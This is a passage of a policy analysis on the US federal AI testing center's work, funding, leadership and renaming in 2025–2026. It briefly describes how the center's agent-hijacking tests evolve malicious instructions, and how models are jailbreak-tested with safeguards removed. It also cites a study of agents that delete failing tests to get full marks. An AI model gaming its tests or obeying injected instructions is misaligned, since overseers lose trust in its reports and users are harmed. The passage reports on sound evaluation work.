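The agreements with developers also continued, and the center signed more of them. In March, NIST listed "3 MOUs with Frontier labs, UK AISI, GSA". This could mean three memoranda of understanding in total, but it probably means three with developers and one each with Britain's institute and the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for other agencies. On May 5, the center announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. MeriTalk reports that it had also renegotiated its 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. The center then had agreements with at least five developers, up from two in August 2024.

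NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* explains that developers often give the center models with weakened or missing safeguards. If a chatbot refuses every request, testers learn that its safeguards work, but not how much it could tell someone who had removed them. The memoranda also waive the companies' terms of service, so staff can try to jailbreak a model without breaking a contract. By May 2026, the center had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models.

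Outsiders can't easily check what changed in the renegotiated agreements. Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, wrote to Lutnick in August and cited press reports that the center had removed documentation about the agreements.

The institute's research on agents also began under its old name, and it published its first hijacking experiments in January 2025. For this work, its staff built a copy of Google's office software and used language models to fill it with thousands of realistic files. They later added a program that evolves attacks. It tries a set of malicious instructions, keeps the ones that come closest to working, varies them and tries again. Staff can then measure how much effort it takes to break each model. A fixed list of attacks often makes a model look more secure than it is, because real attackers adapt when an attack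 fails.

The center's study of agents that cheat on tests is closer to the older idea of safety, since no attacker is involved. An agent told to repair a program might delete the test the program keeps failing, and so get full marks without repairing anything. NIST presented the study under the heading "Securing AI Agent Systems", so in this case the new vocabulary still included a safety problem.

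The guidance changed more than the testing. In the unfinished AI 800-1, the institute advised developers on preventing misuse of their models. In the draft of AI 800-2, which was open for comment until March 31, 2026, the center advises evaluators on making automated tests valid, transparent and reproducible, whatever they are testing for. A related publication, AI 800-3, covers statistics. For example, if a model solves 60 of 100 hacking tasks, the margin of error with so few tasks is about 10 percentage points either way, so a second model that solves 66 may be no better. The two newer publications provide the metrology that Kratsios wanted, but a developer that follows them will know how dangerous its model is and still have no federal advice on what to do next.

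### The DualChem benchmark

One project continued under all three of the center's names. In February 2025, the AI Safety Institute agreed to develop tests with Scale AI, a company that builds evaluations for businesses and governments. Their first joint benchmark, DualChem, came out in October 2026, when the office was called CAISSI. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, Scale had asked which area of national security to start with, and the government chose chemistry.

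DualChem has 600 questions on subjects such as molecule design and chemical synthesis. Experts selected the questions, and reviewers with doctorate-level knowledge checked them. The questions are ambiguous because a chemist could use the same procedure to make something useful or something dangerous, whereas earlier benchmarks concentrated on openly harmful requests. Scale keeps the questions private so that developers can't train their models on them.

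Scale tested about 30 advanced models. They answered roughly half of the questions correctly on average, and the best answered about 67 percent correctly. The models and the experts often gave different assessments of how serious a question's dangerous use was. Even when a model identified a possible harmful use, it usually answered anyway. The researchers had expected models to refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, but found no such pattern.

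The refusal results are more worrying than the accuracy scores. If a model gets each step of a five-step synthesis right 67 percent of the time and its errors are independent, it gets the whole procedure right only about 14 percent of the time. A trained chemist could correct some of the errors, but a novice might not notice them. Scale wanted to learn how much a model helps a novice, and accuracy on written questions is only indirect evidence of that. The refusal finding doesn't have this weakness, and it suggests that teaching a model to recognize a dangerous question is not enough to make it refuse.

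Scale has a commercial interest in government testing, and told FedScoop that it could build similar benchmarks in any field that officials cared about. But the center finished a chemical weapons project it had started as the AI Safety Institute, which suggests it had not abandoned its old mission.

### The halt in published assessments

On June 9, 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, had told the center to pause its public reports on AI models while agencies carried out Trump's new executive order. The center was to continue testing models internally and working with other agencies. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarizes the Journal's story, which relied on unnamed sources.

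The order was Executive Order 14409, which Trump had signed a week earlier. An earlier draft had asked companies for 90 days of access to new models, but after industry complaints the final version asked for about a month, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). Trump assigned the classified cyber tests to the Treasury Secretary and the directors of the NSA and CISA. Some officials complained that this gave a new group work the center was already doing. A year earlier, Lutnick had made the center industry's main point of contact for testing.

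There is a reasonable case for pausing. The Journal linked the instruction to fears that people would use advanced models for cyberattacks or biological weapons. Defenders can use a report that ranks models by hacking ability to prepare for attacks, but criminals can also use it to choose a model. The government may also have wanted to avoid publishing one assessment while it prepared a different one in secret. Both concerns would be stronger reasons to withhold the details of an attack than to withhold every result.

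Senator Ted Budd (2026), a North Carolina Republican, asked the White House on June 26 to let the center publish as much as possible. He wrote that its reports help researchers and help businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models. He accepted that the NSA should work on AI security but wanted it to work with the center. Budd's letter shows that a Republican objected within weeks of the halt, although the Associated Press later dated Congress's questions about it to August.

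The halt did not cover the center's assessments of two Chinese models. It released its report on GLM-5.2 on July 17, 2026, and a joint report with Britain on Kimi K3 later that month. In 2024, the American and British institutes had published joint tests of American models. An American company choosing a model in July 2026 could therefore read a new federal report on a Chinese product's weaknesses, but no equivalent report on the American alternatives. Developers may describe federal tests in their own publications, but they decide what to include.

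Some results on Chinese models were also missing. Khanna complained that the center no longer reported whether these models repeated Chinese propaganda, and asked whether it would test for this in the future. The AI Action Plan called for publishing such findings "as appropriate," which left officials free not to publish them.

In an August 3 letter published by the U.S. Senate (2026), five Democratic senators objected to the secrecy around the June export control order against Anthropic. The Commerce Department had based the order on an undisclosed security concern, which later accounts described as a narrow jailbreak. The senators asked which agencies now judge such risks, what the center's role is, and how officials distinguish an isolated jailbreak from an unacceptable capability. They also asked whether outside experts could help with the tests. Published assessments would have helped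 answer some of these questions, because companies could have compared the finding against Anthropic with results for similar models.

By November 8, the halt had lasted five months. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press article published by ABC News, reported that the center had "stopped publishing its research". That is too broad if "research" includes joint projects such as DualChem, but no new assessment of a particular model is known to have appeared since July. The article contrasts the center with federal car safety researchers, who share their crash-test data with the public.

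Cairncross lost his job on November 19 after a series of national technology outages. The Times of Israel's *White House cyber director fired after national tech outages* (2026) reports that the Pentagon's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, replaced him temporarily. The center is not known to have resumed its reports by the end of November.

The halt is stronger evidence for the critics of securitization than the renaming is. Leicht had warned about secrecy, and in this case the government withheld a kind of finding it used to publish. The halt also complicates Carson's case for accepting the new name. The core testing continued, as he had expected, but people outside the government could learn much less from it.

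### Money and leadership

The institute was in trouble before Lutnick renamed it. In February 2025, Fortune reported fears that layoffs at NIST would cripple it. The institute's director, Elizabeth Kelly, had announced her departure two weeks earlier, and NIST had lost its own director at the start of the year. The Associated Press mentions departures from the center but gives no number, so it is unclear how much expertise was lost in 2025.

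Congress provided up to $10 million for the center in fiscal 2026, which the Associated Press puts at about one-eighth of the British institute's annual budget. If one specialist costs $250,000 a year in salary and overhead, the full $10 million would pay for 40 people and leave nothing for computing. The center has to test models from at least five American developers, follow China's releases, write guidance and support adoption in several industries. With so little money, a new task can displace an old one even if nobody decides to drop it.

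In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, as the center's director, then replaced him within days. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, reports that the department changed its mind while Burns was completing the formalities of joining. Khanna wrote that the White House ousted him after four days in the job, and that many people blamed the White House's hostility toward Anthropic. The administration had declared Anthropic a supply chain risk after a dispute over military use of its models, which makes that explanation plausible but doesn't prove it.

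Burns's replacement, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), a department official said the appointment had always been temporary, and the department expected to name a successor within weeks. Arvind Raman became the center's acting director three weeks after being sworn in as director of NIST, and he still held both posts in November. The center had a dispute with the White House over its reports, and the head of a whole agency has limited time to defend one small office.

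The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) argues that gutted agencies and the influence of outside interests undermine trust in the administration's ability to oversee AI. The record of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation partly supports this argument. Its staff kept producing technically serious work, but on a small budget and without stable leadership.

### Reporting to the White House

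Two former government officials also told the Associated Press (AP) that officials at the center had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The two asked for anonymity to protect current staff. Their account fits a report CNA had carried in October that some of the center's officials would move to the White House. The White House did not answer the AP's specific questions about the center.

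Some people quoted in the article think the arrangement could help. Trump has shown little interest in regulating AI, and a center close to him might gain prominence and money. It might also get a faster response. If the center found that a new model could guide a novice through making a pathogen, a White House office could bring together the health, energy and intelligence agencies the same day.

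Critics fear that political appointees could soften or suppress findings to please the technology industry. An administration in a dispute with one developer might also pressure the center to exaggerate the dangers of that developer's models. A company that suspected this would have less reason to hand over an unprotected version for testing.

The center has never been independent in a strong sense, since Lutnick could rewrite its tasks by himself. The main protections for its results were its distance from the White House and its practice of publishing them. When the center publishes its methods and scores, outsiders can look for signs that someone has changed a conclusion. The reporting arrangement is therefore more worrying during a halt in publication than it would have been a year earlier. Its informality adds to the problem because Congress has no written order showing who may edit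 a report.

The center may also have to compete with a new body for influence. On October 4, Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal work on AI, led by the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton. Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force* names other leaders from the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon and the government's personnel office, but none from the Commerce Department. TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’* reports that the Force has 120 days to make recommendations, and that its subjects include cybersecurity, biosecurity, standards and how AI companies report breaches. The center already works on most of these. Putting the head of the intelligence agencies in charge of civilian AI policy is also one of the signs critics of securitization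 had warned about.

### The second renaming

Trump's order of September 29, 2026 is a useful second test of whether names matter, because it changed the terminology and almost nothing else. When Lutnick announced the center's new name in June 2025, he also announced a new list of tasks. In the 2026 order, which Hindustan Times reprints in full, Trump kept the legal definition of AI but told the executive branch not even to acknowledge the term "artificial intelligence" where the order applies. The center became CAISSI within two weeks, and no new list of tasks is known to have come with that name.

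The White House gave accuracy as the reason for the new name, which a fact sheet quoted by MeriTalk says "conveys the true capabilities" of current systems. Hindustan Times describes the purpose as improving AI's image, and cites a poll in which 71 percent of respondents wanted stricter rules for AI and 73 percent would oppose a new data center in their community.

Although the technology NASA uses stayed the same, the order had practical effects. Space.com obtained a NASA plan to change websites, publications and job titles in four phases lasting into December. Its article *'We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself'* reports that NASA described one technical update as "a breaking change", meaning it would disrupt other software. For instance, a program that looks for records labeled "AI" stops finding them when the label becomes "SI".

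The new term is also less precise than the old one. Under the order, a spam filter counts as super intelligence. In *Announcing FAI's Super Intelligence Team*, Samuel Hammond adopted the term for the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, but limited it to "highly persistent, goal-directed agents" that outperform human experts in several ways. He gave spam filters as an example of mere AI. An official who reads a warning about the risks of "SI" has to find out which meaning the writer intended.

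Kratsios had until November 28 to propose a legal definition that reflects the technology's growing capabilities. No proposal is known to have been made public by the end of November. He may still have met the deadline, because the order requires him to submit the proposal to the president, not to publish it.

DualChem came out after the second renaming with its subject unchanged, which suggests that a new name has little effect on technical work when no new instructions come with it. But two months is a short time to judge by. The center's staff were being drawn closer to the White House during the same period, so if their work changes in 2027, the new reporting arrangement will be a more likely cause than the new name.

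### The White House accord

Trump and the heads of six AI companies agreed to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence hours before he signed the renaming order. The companies promised to hire outside auditors, who will assess whether AI systems work as their designers intended. They also promised to keep their systems from hacking or accessing other computers "in unintended ways", according to Hindustan Times' account of the Force. These promises concern safety in the engineers' sense. The administration asked companies to commit to much of what "safety" covers after it had removed the word from the center's name.

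Trump described the voluntary accord as "tremendous self-policing", and his administration has not explained how it will monitor whether companies comply. The reported terms give the center no role, although its staff have tested these companies' models and could judge whether an audit was thorough.

An auditor chosen by the company it audits has a conflict of interest. A firm that earns $3 million a year from checking a developer's models may hesitate to write a report that loses it the contract. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), published the day before the accord, proposes a federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditors and assign them to companies. Companies that joined would pay fees into a common fund. Auditors would then have less reason to please any one customer. Joining would be voluntary, however, so a developer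 with something to hide could stay out. The proposal also depends on a federal body that politicians can't easily influence, and the paper itself argues that recent Supreme Court decisions have made such bodies harder to maintain.

### The bill to put the center into law

A law would protect the center more than any change of name. On June 25, 2026, the House science committee voted unanimously for a bill by Representative Obernolte that would establish the center in statute. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that the bill would call it the Center for AI Security and Innovation. The new name would keep the initials CAISI but replace "standards" with "security". It would also restore "AI", because the president's order applies only as far as the law permits.

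The bill would authorize $20 million a year from fiscal 2027 to 2032, twice the 2026 amount but about a quarter of the budget of the center's British counterpart. Obernolte called this insufficient for the center's responsibilities. He offered amendments to raise the amount to $100 million and to remove a limit on hiring technical experts, then withdrew both because he didn't yet know the right numbers. Authorization only permits spending, so Congress would still have to provide the money each year.

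The committee approved a separate bill directing NIST to support research and standards for tracing the origin of digital content. Kelly had worked on that subject in 2024, but Lutnick left it off his list. Members of both parties were therefore willing to restore part of the older agenda, at least within NIST.

The bill would protect the center from a Commerce Secretary acting alone, but it might not have prevented the events of 2026. A president can leave an office without a permanent director, and officials can withhold its reports unless the law requires publication. Congress could require the center to publish a summary of each evaluation within a fixed period, with an exception for details that would help an attacker.

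The bill is not known to have passed either chamber by the end of November. If it doesn't become law before the new Congress meets in January 2027, it will lapse, and its supporters will have to reintroduce it in a House and Senate under Democratic control.
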